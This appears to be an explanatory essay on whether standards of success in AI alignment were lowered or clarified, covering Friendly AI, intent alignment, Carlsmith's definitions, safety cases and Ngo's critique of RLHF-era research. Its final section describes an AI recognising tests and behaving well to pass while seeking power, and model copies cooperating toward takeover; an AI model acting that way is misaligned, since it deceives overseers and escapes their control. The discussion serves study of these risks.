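# Were the standards for success in AI alignment lowered or clarified?

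## What a standard of success is, and which ones are in dispute

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, and above all to keep very capable systems from acting against humanity. The worry is that a machine far smarter than any person, with goals its makers did not intend, could take control of the world or kill everyone. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher, wrote an early book-length treatment of the problem, using the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2026, the companies that build the largest AI models and the government institutes that test them did much of the research.

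In the 2000s, the researchers who named the problem wanted to use mathematical proof to help secure an AI's goals. In 2026, developers mostly argue that the risk from a given model is acceptably low. Some observers think this change clarified the real problem. Others think the standard was lowered to what the field could achieve. A third group thinks it was the pessimists who changed their standard, by asking for more over time.

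The dispute matters because "alignment is on track" and "alignment is unsolved" are both incomplete claims without a standard of success. A researcher who takes success to mean that this year's models mostly follow instructions can report steady progress. A colleague who takes it to mean that a superintelligence would be safe can report very little progress from the same experiments. Even if they agree on every result, they will probably disagree about whether to train the next model.

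### The parts of a standard

A success standard is a statement of what must be true of which systems, and with what certainty, before alignment counts as achieved. People can change one of these parts without changing the others.

The target is the property or outcome that the standard requires, such as good values, obedience to the operator, or no takeover. KurzweilAI's introduction for lay readers, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, made clear that "Friendly" referred to outward behaviour and implied no particular internal design. Yudkowsky (2004) made the target more specific in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were",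 so far as those wishes agree. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and says his "volition" is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same reasoning to the whole species and to moral questions that nobody has yet thought to ask.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, chose a much narrower goal. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned, provided it believed that the person wanted apples. This definition, called intent alignment, covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned AI could even build an unaligned one by mistake. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical failure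 as a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run. He also called his definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and harder still to say what "what the operator wants" means.

Scope is the set of systems that a standard covers. In 2001, Yudkowsky's standard covered every AI that had advanced to making real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and everything beyond that point, "perhaps far beyond". He therefore ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He reasoned like an engineer who expects both minivans and tanks to cross a bridge and so builds it for tanks. A 2026 risk finding covers far less, usually one model and the uses its developer allows.

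Assurance is how confident one must be that a system meets the target, and what kind of argument or evidence must show it. Proof is the most demanding kind, and it requires a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do. "Provable Friendliness" is the idea, often attributed to Yudkowsky, that an AI must be proven Friendly, though what he wanted proven is in dispute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An "acceptable-risk argument" is any argument that the remaining risk is low enough to proceed, whether or not it is a full safety case.

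*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, separates the target from the assurance that a system meets it. It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals, a definition that doesn't require evidence. It then argues that an implementation that merely seems to work is not enough, even when backed by extensive testing and a gut feeling, and that researchers also need a theoretical understanding of why their confidence is justified. The paper compares this to chess programming, where a programmer needs a definition of checkmate and the idea of a tree of possible moves before there is any good reason to trust a shortcut.

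Even here the wording changed. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which announced the agenda, quotes it as calling this theoretical understanding "necessary". A copy of the agenda that cites work dated 2015, and so is probably the later text, has "important" instead. The demand for assurance became a little weaker, while the target and the scope stayed the same. One adjective is not enough to support a broad conclusion, but anyone describing MIRI's 2014 standard has to choose between the two wordings.

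A standard of success also includes a tolerated loss, which is the amount of harm, or of benefit given up, that is compatible with success. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought programmer error was nearly certain and planned for it, but he would not allow an error from which nobody could recover. In 2004 he wrote that the programmers did not need to get the procedure for extrapolating humanity's wishes exactly right the first time, but that the attempt must fail visibly and safely if those wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

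The standards also differ in who judges success. For intent alignment, the measure is what the operator wants. For CEV, the judge is humanity as it would be after a great deal of thought, and its verdict could include switching the system off. In a risk finding, the developer usually judges its own model, sometimes with a government institute observing. A system could satisfy one of these judges while failing the others.

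### Carlsmith's six components

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has published the most explicit breakdown of this sort. Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, divides any AI safety goal into six components and then fills in each one for the goal of "solving the alignment problem":

- Capability profile: what the AI should be able to do. Carlsmith chooses the dangerous case, an agent that plans over long periods, understands its strategic position and has vastly superhuman general abilities.
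- Safety properties: what the AI should not do. It must not cause or join a bad takeover, meaning one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of its designers and users.
- Elicitation: what work people want to be able to get out of it, which may be less than it is capable of. They must get enough to contribute significantly to the main benefits of superintelligence.
- Competitiveness: how the safe methods compare with other ways of building a similar system. They must be good enough that no one else causes a takeover by building something less safe.
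- Verification: how confident people want to be that all of the above holds. Strictly speaking, he requires no confidence at all.
- Scaling: how confident people want to be that the same methods would work on more capable models. Again, strictly, he requires none.

The capability profile is a matter of scope, safety properties and elicitation make up the target, and verification and scaling belong to assurance. Competitiveness does not clearly fit any of the parts described above. It depends on the rest of the world, so a developer could meet it one year and fail it the next without changing its own system.

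On verification, Carlsmith thinks that success is a fact about the AI, whether or not anybody knows it, and that researchers should not aim for a proof or a guarantee. By this definition, a company could solve alignment and never find out. The definition is coherent, and it usefully separates "the system is safe" from "we are entitled to say that the system is safe". But it cannot settle by itself whether anyone should release a model, because the people who decide have only their evidence to go on. Carlsmith accepts that verification matters in practice and discusses it at length elsewhere in the notes.

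He places his standard between two others. The higher one, which he says he absorbed from his early reading of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires an AI that people would happily give almost arbitrary power. He considers this unnecessarily ambitious. The lower one requires only an AI that can perform a single feat of advanced technology with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. He sets it aside because he wants to know what it would mean to solve the problem more fully. His own standard would be met if people merely controlled a superintelligence and got the work they wanted from it, even if it didn't share human values.

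He separates solving the problem from two lesser outcomes. People "avoid" the problem if no bad takeover happens and they don't build superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They "handle" it if they build such agents and escape takeover, even if they can't get anything useful from them. He tolerates some loss in every case, such as AIs running 10% slower or benefits arriving late.

Six months later, Carlsmith published a more polished account, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). It asks for slightly more on elicitation, requiring the agents' main beneficial capabilities where the notes had required a significant portion of the benefits. He also lists stricter standards that he declines to adopt. These would require methods that stay safe up to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, methods that do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals, permanent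 security against loss of control, such security for perhaps the first few decades, or extreme motivational perfection in the AIs. He declines mainly because he thinks humans should not try to work all of this out in advance, when safe superintelligent help would be better placed to do it.

Carlsmith's text makes clear that, because of that choice, one developer could "solve" alignment in his sense even if a rogue AI built by someone else had already escaped and could no longer be stopped. "Solved" therefore does not mean that the danger is over, and reading it that way would seriously misrepresent his view.

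### Six dated standards

A pivotal act is a limited task, done with a powerful AI, that would end the period of acute danger from other AIs. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's minimum standard was an AI that could carry out such a task with a less than 50% chance of mass death. The last row of the table summarizes the usual form of a developer's finding in 2026 and does not quote any one company.

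| Year | Standard | Target | Scope | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky: Friendly AI | Actions that benefit humans and do not harm them | Every AI that makes real-world plans, however powerful | No unrecoverable error; plenty of safety margin |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky: CEV | What humanity would want if it knew more and thought better | A self-improving superintelligence | Trust in a design only as far as it visibly works |
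| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein: "aligned" | Reliable pursuit of beneficial goals | Smarter-than-human systems | Theoretical understanding of why confidence is justified |
| 2018 | Christiano: intent alignment | Trying to do what the operator wants | Powerful AI systems | None stated |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky: the minimum | A pivotal act without mass death | An AI capable of the act | Chance of disaster below 50% |
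| 2026 | A developer's risk finding | No catastrophe from the model | One current model in its stated uses | Remaining risk acceptably low |

### What "lowered" and "clarified" mean

Lowering a standard means demanding less, such as a weaker property of the same systems or weaker evidence for the same property. Clarifying a standard means stating the same aim more precisely, or distinguishing aims that had shared one name.

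*Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, by a writer who goes by Roko, argues that "alignment" covers two jobs. "Aimability" is getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" is choosing goals that would lead to the best outcomes. In Roko's informal Twitter polls, people split about evenly over which of the two the word meant. Such polls have little statistical value, but the results fit his complaint that the term is ambiguous. Separating the two jobs clarifies the term without lowering the standard for either. But if a research group then used the distinction to limit its work to aimability, and still used "alignment" to mean both jobs, it would have lowered its standard.

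The words "the same thing" in the definition of lowering need care because the target, scope and assurance all change between the first and last rows of the table. A modest finding about one current model lowers the 2001 standard if its developer, or anyone else, presents it as the answer to Yudkowsky's original question, but not if they present it only as a finding about that model.

A single revision can also both clarify a standard and lower it. Yudkowsky's 2001 book includes an imaginary AI that runs traffic in a society bitterly divided over which side of the road to drive on. Suppose, to extend his example, that the authorities first require the AI to "direct traffic well" and want its engineers to be certain that it will never cause a death. They later require the AI to keep accidents as few as possible, and the engineers to be 95% confident that there will be fewer than last year.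 The target is clearer because it replaces "well" with the number of accidents, which both factions cared about all along. The assurance is lower because the engineers need only 95% confidence instead of certainty, and some deaths are tolerated instead of none. The two changes have to be judged separately, since someone could accept the clearer target and still reject the 95%.

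## The case that the standard was clarified

People who think the field clarified its standard believe that the early goal combined several problems under one name, and that separating them lost nothing essential. They have four main arguments: an AI's motives are a separate problem from its skill and from ethics; people can be safe and enjoy most of the benefits of AI without an AI that shares their values; engineers always allow some margin of error; and a standard that nobody can apply is useless. Someone could accept any one of these arguments without the others.

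### Separating motives from competence

Christiano's 2018 essay compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what an employer wants but may misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect. His definition of alignment leaves out such mistakes, which are failures of competence. He also sets aside the question of what is right. An aligned AI would try to work that out and, like a person, might fail.

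He makes the definition more precise with a distinction from philosophy. The AI that buys the wrong fruit is trying to do whatever the operator wants (*de dicto*), although the specific thing it is trying to do, buying apples, is not what the operator wants (*de re*). His definition requires only the first. An aligned AI would also judge when to ask, weighing how important the choice is and how confident it is against how annoying another question would be.

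Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the best-known defence of this split in the comments. One way to divide the problem is to define good behaviour first and then build a system that achieves it. Christiano's way is to build a system that tries to help and then make it competent. Shah preferred the second because it isolates the urgent part. A system that is trying to help can still blunder, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. He also expected such a system to realise easily that it should help people understand their own values and take no drastic, irreversible action until they did. If he is right, the question that Yudkowsky's CEV was meant to answer remains, but people can work on it later and with better help.

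Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, objected that the split moves problems he considers urgent to the "competence" side and implies that they matter less. An AI that sincerely wants to help could give people power faster than they develop morally. It could also offer them pleasures far more addictive than video games, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He doubted that caution about irreversible actions would solve this, because almost every action has effects that nobody can undo, and an AI needs to know a good deal about human values to tell which of them matter.

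Christiano's essay said he liked broader definitions less, partly because they include problems he thought much less urgent. In the comments, he said he should not have written that, because it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities, and that it was not obvious that alignment was a higher priority than the problems he had left out. This concession matters because treating the other problems as separate is a clarification, while saying they can wait is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence. A company that works only on motives cannot cite Christiano's definition as a reason to ignore the rest.

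Dai also doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. He imagined a program that imitates a well-meaning human and can put questions to a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the machine starts working towards harmful ends, and the world is destroyed. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation never wanted that result. When Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah said that it had no single motivation, but that if pressed he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. But this makes alignment relative to a range of situations, and Dai asked when anyone could call the problem solved. Christiano's definition gives a target but leaves open which situations an AI must handle.

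Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, raised a similar difficulty about inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from how they behave. If the method starts from bad assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer an entirely wrong goal. She asked where to draw the line between an AI that is mistaken about what its user wants and one that is pursuing something else. Shah thought the AI in her example was not aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment is too vague and that, where it is clear, it is too weak to address the urgent core of the problem. The apples and oranges case is easy because the error is small and the AI would correct it if told. It is much less clear what "trying" adds when a very capable system makes large errors that are hard to notice.

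### How the word "alignment" was adopted

Part of the disagreement is about who changed the meaning of "alignment". *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* (2023) complained that OpenAI was counting toxic and biased answers as alignment failures. It insisted that the goal of alignment is to keep AI from killing everyone, and that nobody should dilute this goal. Christiano replied in the comments that "alignment" had never meant that.

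He says he first encountered the word in "value alignment", computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase for matching an AI's goals to human values. MIRI then used "aligned" in 2014 for systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Both definitions require more than human survival. Christiano used the term "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" as a name for what Bostrom had called the control problem, meaning how to get an AI to serve the people who build it. Christiano's version was slightly narrower because it excluded methods such as locking an AI in a secure environment. In 2018 he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood what Bensinger intended.

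Christiano most strongly criticized a definition that Yudkowsky used, under which alignment is the whole study of how to build advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. He called this an "absolutely terrible definition" because almost anything might count and people end up arguing about the word. He thought the community had defined its terms badly and slipped contested claims about the world into the definitions, rather than that a company had corrupted a clear term. He said he cared a lot about keeping AI from killing everyone, but thought people should give that aim its own name, such as "AI existential safety". A comment in another thread compares the problem to defining a dog as a pet that either barks or meows, which would predictably cause confusion.

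Dai wanted to keep "alignment" for the broad problem and use "motivation" for Christiano's part of it. Christiano answered that most existing uses of "alignment" would then have to change, and that "beneficial AI" was already available for the broad problem. Dai worried that someone might read that a researcher was cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, take the word in MIRI's sense, and conclude that the whole problem was easier than the researcher meant to suggest. Christiano agreed that he should be careful to say what any line of work does and does not aim to achieve, and he later settled on the term "intent alignment".

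The history supports Christiano on his main point. Even a commenter who defended the 2023 complaint conceded that "alignment" had never referred exclusively to existential risk, though he thought it usually had on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. But the same history weakens the view that the standard was only clarified. If the early definitions required more than survival, then a field that now aims mainly at survival, or at obedience, has a lower standard.

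Christiano's defence is that MIRI's definition was practically the same as his own. He argued that nobody could have meant that an aligned AI never pursues a harmful subgoal, since that would take perfect knowledge of the world. Dai pointed to the word "reliably" in MIRI's definition, arguing that most people would say an AI that correctly buys oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than one that wrongly buys apples. On the wording alone, Dai seems to be right, and MIRI's definition covered some degree of success as well as effort.

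### Safety and benefits without shared values

Carlsmith defends a narrower target on different grounds. In a 2025 essay, he judges any outcome by whether people avoided losing control and whether they gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He counts losing control as failure, safety without the benefits as a "costly non-failure", and safety with them as a "victory". Solving the alignment problem is only one way to achieve victory, as the table of his three kinds of safe outcome shows.

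| Outcome | Superintelligent agents built? | Their main abilities safely available? | Main benefits within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided | No | Does not apply | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handled | Yes | No | Perhaps, by other means |
| Solved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "other means" include AI tools that do not act as agents, AI agents only somewhat better than humans but much faster, and humans with enhanced minds. "Access" means some people could get the benefits if they chose to. A totalitarian regime could therefore have solved the alignment problem in this sense even if it used its superintelligence mainly for bad ends.

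Loss of control also has a narrow meaning. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, and humans lose control when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, whether or not those AIs coordinate. If people freely hand power to AIs and the result is bad, that is a different kind of disaster. Carlsmith thinks earlier writers too often merged two questions: how to stop AIs from taking power that nobody meant them to have, and how to make sure any power they hold is used well.

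He also reconstructs the reasoning that made shared values seem necessary. Suppose a superintelligent AI has long-term goals. Neither outside limits nor inner rules such as "don't lie" will contain it, and it will not let anyone correct it or switch it off, so it will pursue its goals to the extreme. Unless those goals are exactly right, the resulting future will contain almost nothing of value. Anyone who accepts every step will conclude that the AI must share human values almost perfectly.

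Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He thinks that limiting an AI's options and giving it rule-like motives can both probably contribute to safety, and that people should keep the ability to correct their systems. He finds the most extreme claims about the fragility of human values counterintuitive. If he is right, shared values were a precaution against a predicted kind of superintelligence, not part of what success meant. If that prediction was wrong, people can drop the precaution and be just as safe. But declining to assume the prediction doesn't refute it, and if it is correct, his standard leaves out something people need to survive.

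His standard still depends partly on motives, because some superintelligent AIs must choose, given the options they actually have, to help people design the next generation safely. If those AIs report that they cannot find a safe way to go further, he argues, humans planning everything in advance would have done no better.

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 notes thought the definition was too broad, and would not call alignment solved if good behaviour came only from intense or exploitative control. The commenter proposed also requiring that the controls not go far beyond what people now consider acceptable for humans. Carlsmith replied that good outcomes in the real world almost always come from a mix of limits and motives, as they do with humans. He was reluctant to add a moral condition because that would raise the hard question of whether AIs have interests that matter. But he agreed that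 it seems a bit weird to say "solved" when the AIs are like prisoners who would kill their captors at the first decent chance. He wondered whether he should talk instead about solving the problem of existential risk from power-seeking AI, which was his real concern.

Carlsmith had already called the definition "somewhat deviant" in the notes, and wrote that he had deliberately made it so. His 2025 essay kept the old name. A reader who knows his definitions will not be misled, but his reply to the commenter suggests that he had defined a related problem that he thought was more important than the traditional one.

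### Working to a tolerance

Engineers do not normally promise that a system is safe whatever happens. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which argue only that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". On this view, a developer who states how much risk is acceptable and in what context is following established engineering practice. Even Yudkowsky's 2001 bridge analogy relied on a generous safety margin.

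Geoffrey Irving and Marie Buhl have promoted safety cases for AI from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Safety Cases* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe. Developers already publish safety frameworks, which list the main risks and the steps planned against them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents safety cases as a way to put those plans into action. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* adds that they put the burden on the developer, who has to argue that the system is safe enough instead of testing it and hoping for the best.

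The advocates also reject the charge that the required evidence has become weaker. When AISI was planning this work, it wrote that tests of what a model could do were enough for existing models, which lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of human control, but that more capable models would need other arguments. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists a widening range of arguments. A December 2024 template covers the argument that a model is unable to do serious harm through cyberattacks. A January 2025 sketch covers AI control, which means safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. By May 2025 there was a sketch of a case that a model is aligned, based on training AIs to debate each other. The target stays roughly the same in this programme, but more dangerous models require more assurance, so the standard is not being lowered.

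However, a safety case does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could write equally rigorous cases, one showing that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million and the other that it is at most one in a hundred, and the second would have accepted a far greater risk. Tolerances are normal in engineering, so having one is no sign of a lowered standard, but this does not establish that any particular tolerance is low enough.

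A commenter on *Safety Cases Explained* calls safety cases the only sane way to deploy AI, but doubts that the usual way of making them will work for AI. People assure one another that they have thought of everything and then discover that they have not, as when the rising moon set off an early-warning system for nuclear attack. The commenter thinks this is especially likely with an AI that developers train instead of building part by part, and that once it is smarter than they are, they should expect it to think of things they have missed.

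The practice is also young. When AISI published its first template, it said nobody yet knew the best way to write safety cases for the most advanced AI. It called the template a proof of concept that covered only some of the relevant arguments. A full case might also have to show, for example, that the developer has a sound safety culture.

### A standard people can use

A standard gives researchers little help in choosing what to do next if nobody can meet it, or even check whether a system meets it. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022) approves of OpenAI's aim of building aligned AI assistants for this reason, calling it more tractable than solving the full problem. *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* questions whether a full solution exists. It argues that nobody expects a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability", and that alignment may be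 no different. Carlsmith, who declined the stricter standards for a similar reason, thinks the debate has been too attached to solving "the whole future".

In his exchange with Kosoy, Shah used a numerical example to show that a less robust plan can be the better bet. Somebody will flip a fair coin 21 times, out of your sight, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that reports each flip with a 1% chance of error, or you can try to build a perfect machine, with a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for attempting the perfect one and guessing if it isn't ready. Shah did not claim that the example modelled intent alignment accurately.

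Critics answer that a goal's difficulty doesn't affect whether people need to reach it. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* admits that nobody has a realistic plan for solving alignment, but insists that "reality doesn't grade on a curve". This is in some tension with the post's complaint that OpenAI's goals are hard to measure and perhaps impossible to achieve, since stricter goals would be even harder to measure and achieve. Its objection to the order of the work is harder to dismiss. OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, then use AI to help people evaluate AI, and then have AI do alignment research. The post argues that the first two steps bring humanity closer to extinction, and that only success at the third would undo the damage. A standard that suits the early steps could therefore lead a developer to a stage where it no longer protects anyone.

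*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* approves of the plan but also finds nothing in it about ending the period of acute risk or working out what future humanity wants. A commenter on *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake* raises the related worry that safety-minded companies treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem and ignore its philosophical side. The commenter put the probability that they are wrong at 70%.

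A standard that nobody can meet still guides the decision of whether to build the system at all. If people need a certain level of safety to survive and cannot reach it, they should wait. Carlsmith leaves room for this when he says people should accept a costly non-failure if necessary. The argument from usefulness is therefore much stronger for a researcher choosing a project than for a company deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

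Kosoy thought researchers could work towards realistic mathematical models while preparing fallbacks in case time ran out, so they did not have to choose between the two kinds of standard. Trial and error would risk too great a loss with a spacecraft on its way to Mars or a superintelligent AI, she argued, so people need theory to work out what their tests on weaker systems imply. Shah's coin game leaves this difficulty out because the player knows from the start that the easy machine makes an error on 1% of flips, and nobody has a comparable figure for a superintelligent AI.

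## The case that the standard was lowered

Critics who think the standard fell focus more on the work researchers came to call alignment than on how they defined the term. Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) makes the case in detail. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, where he worked on safety, and OpenAI in 2021. He writes that the standards for what counts as alignment research "have fallen dramatically over time". He describes how people who wanted AI to be safe helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build more powerful systems, until the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes AI able to do more) lost most of its meaning. He includes his younger self among those at fault.

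### A first step and the step after it

Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing three proposals for scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many systems that imitate humans into a more capable one, in the hope that if imitating people is safe, the combination will be too. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate between AIs. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the next AI's work.

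These researchers mostly built something simpler, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to Ngo, they justified this as a first step towards scalable oversight. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments, then moved on to language models and eventually to InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. He thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done very little of this work differently. For example, the theory behind iterated amplification relied heavily on imitation being safe, but all of the language-model papers added RLHF because it made the models perform better.

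Ngo says the step meant to follow RLHF "to a first approximation" never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI. It replaced human feedback with AI feedback in a method called Constitutional AI, then used models to write tests and help search for faults. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither went very far. If he is right, the field accepted RLHF as alignment work because of what it was expected to lead to, and continued to accept it after it led to something else.

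However, he grants that debate has substantive theoretical results and says he has not yet tried to evaluate Irving's mathematical work on it. AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate is also, at least on paper, a later step of the kind he finds missing.

In the essay's comment thread, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended studying RLHF before debate. He thinks researchers need to study a simple method before they can understand a complicated one. If they had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether the human labels alone were enough. This is a good answer to the complaint that RLHF came first, but Marks doesn't say how long a first step should count as progress towards the second. Ngo expects most current work on grading hard-to-check tasks to be good enough to produce training data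 for today's models, but not to oversee much more capable ones. Researchers can test that prediction as models improve.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic's first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, describes an attempt to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a passage that Ngo quotes, the paper says most earlier alignment research had dealt with very specialized systems, tried one technique on part of the problem, or been rather speculative. It argues that researchers once had an excuse for this, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to study, but that with large language models available, it was time to "tackle alignment directly".

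Ngo finds this "ironic to the point of absurdity". He argues that Anthropic was inventing assistants in order to have something to make helpful, honest and harmless, rather than making existing ones safer.

Ngo thinks "helpful" merged alignment with capabilities research, since a more capable assistant is usually more helpful, and that "harmless" then added control over what models may say. In Anthropic's next paper on such assistants, the main examples of harm involve gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy", and opinions on gay marriage. A later paper, on attacking models to find their faults, lists six kinds of harm in its introduction. Ngo classes three as ideological, two as common pretexts for censorship, and only one, leaking personal data, as clearly non-partisan. Whether or not one shares his politics, none of the six involves an AI taking power.

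Honesty served a similar purpose at OpenAI. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who co-wrote an early paper on AI safety problems, making a case for WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project. The argument was roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In the thread, someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

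*Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, found that about half of those it examined were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer cannot use the rise to show that its alignment work succeeded. The property being measured can still have value, however. Marks points out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so he expects any real progress on alignment to make products more valuable too.

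### From research to success

These examples concern what counts as research, and a field can define research broadly without changing what counts as success. Breeding a better laboratory mouse can be cancer research, but nobody who does it thinks they have cured cancer. Ngo has not lowered his own standard for success. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, and says most of the intellectual progress on it comes from people close to the field.

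In the comments, he describes how one kind of lowering might lead to the other. Type 1 research aims directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 aims to make more type 1 research possible, and type 3 aims to make more type 2 research possible. In what he calls a very stylized history, MIRI's research and Christiano's early theory were type 1. Christiano's work at OpenAI was presented as type 2, and people began to treat it as a central example of alignment research. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling up of OpenAI's language models and now runs Anthropic, claimed to be doing type 3 work, since larger models would help research like Christiano's. People then came to see Amodei as a central example of someone who cares about alignment.

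Even if each link in this chain is sound, people may stop checking whether the chain still leads back to type 1, and then report a larger or more obliging model as progress on the original problem.

Anthropic's first paper is the best evidence in the essay that the standard was lowered. The passage Ngo quotes describes alignment as a single problem that earlier researchers could mostly approach only indirectly, but that Anthropic could now work on directly. However, the passage describes starting work on the problem rather than solving it, and the title calls the assistant a "laboratory". The essay gives good evidence that it became easier for work to count as alignment research. It also gives grounds for suspecting that it became easier to count alignment as achieved, but no clear case of a developer claiming to have achieved it.

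### How a requirement can disappear

A standard can fall unannounced if its name stays the same. Ngo told Marks to think of "safe" as a totally different predicate for past, current and future systems. He suggested giving up both "safe" and "aligned" for a while and asking which concrete properties of today's models might survive a great increase in capability. A system may be safe because it can't do much or because it would not do harm if it could, and the first kind of safety disappears as the system becomes more capable.

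Christiano's history of the term showed that "alignment" never had a single agreed meaning. But to argue that the standard was lowered, critics need only show that early definitions required more than later work delivered.

People who think the standard was lowered also find the timing suspicious. In 2014, MIRI asked for a theoretical understanding that nobody had. Once companies had large language models, the task became getting the models to behave well, and Anthropic's paper explicitly cited their arrival as its reason. Raemon, a participant in the thread, suggested that this might keep happening because companies are naturally motivated to solve problems that are easy to see and understand, and much less motivated to solve obscure ones. A standard made up of the problems companies have solved would therefore leave out the obscure ones, however serious.

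The timing doesn't settle whether the standard was lowered, because any young science studies what its tools allow. But a field that has only postponed its harder requirements should be able to list them and say when it plans to return to them. Shah did at least part of this when he deferred questions about human values until an AI could help with them. RLHF also came with a plan for what should follow, but according to Ngo, nobody noted when that plan failed.

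Ngo describes something similar at Anthropic. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that the company should not advance capabilities, outsiders and employees could have responded properly when it began to do so. Ngo wants people to state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and then to admit it when events disprove those beliefs or say clearly that they have changed their minds. People could still lower a standard, but they would have to do it openly.

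### When the system can fool its testers

A capable AI might recognize a test, and if it wanted power that it could not yet take, behaving well would be its best way to pass. This possibility weakens the comparison with ordinary engineering that defenders of a tolerance for risk make, because a bridge behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

Marks set out the kind of standard that this possibility threatens. Suppose that developers build AI systems in generations. Each generation must meet two conditions:

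1. It does not successfully take over.
2. It is useful enough to help people ensure that the next generation meets both conditions.

The second condition is that the system does not sabotage the work and is good enough at it to help. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If the first generation passes and each generation ensures that the next one passes, no generation ever takes over. Unlike in a proof, however, errors can accumulate. If each of 20 generations independently had a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be about 82%.

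Today's systems pass the first condition because they are unable to take over. Marks expects the outcome to depend later on factors such as how well people have protected computers against attack, how good a model's safeguards are, and how likely the model is to try to take over.

Ngo objects that developers have no solid way to tell how close they are to a takeover, so they can keep believing that the plan works until the takeover happens. He compares them to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only while the population stayed divided. Copies of one model may find it far easier to act together, and he worries that the strong, shared character Anthropic gives its Claude models will make their cooperation even more reliable. He proposes instead to test whether each generation of AI gains more power for itself than humans gain from using it. He admits that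 it is hard to say what counts as control. Still, a system could fail his test before it was strong enough to take over, while Marks's first condition fails only when a takeover succeeds.

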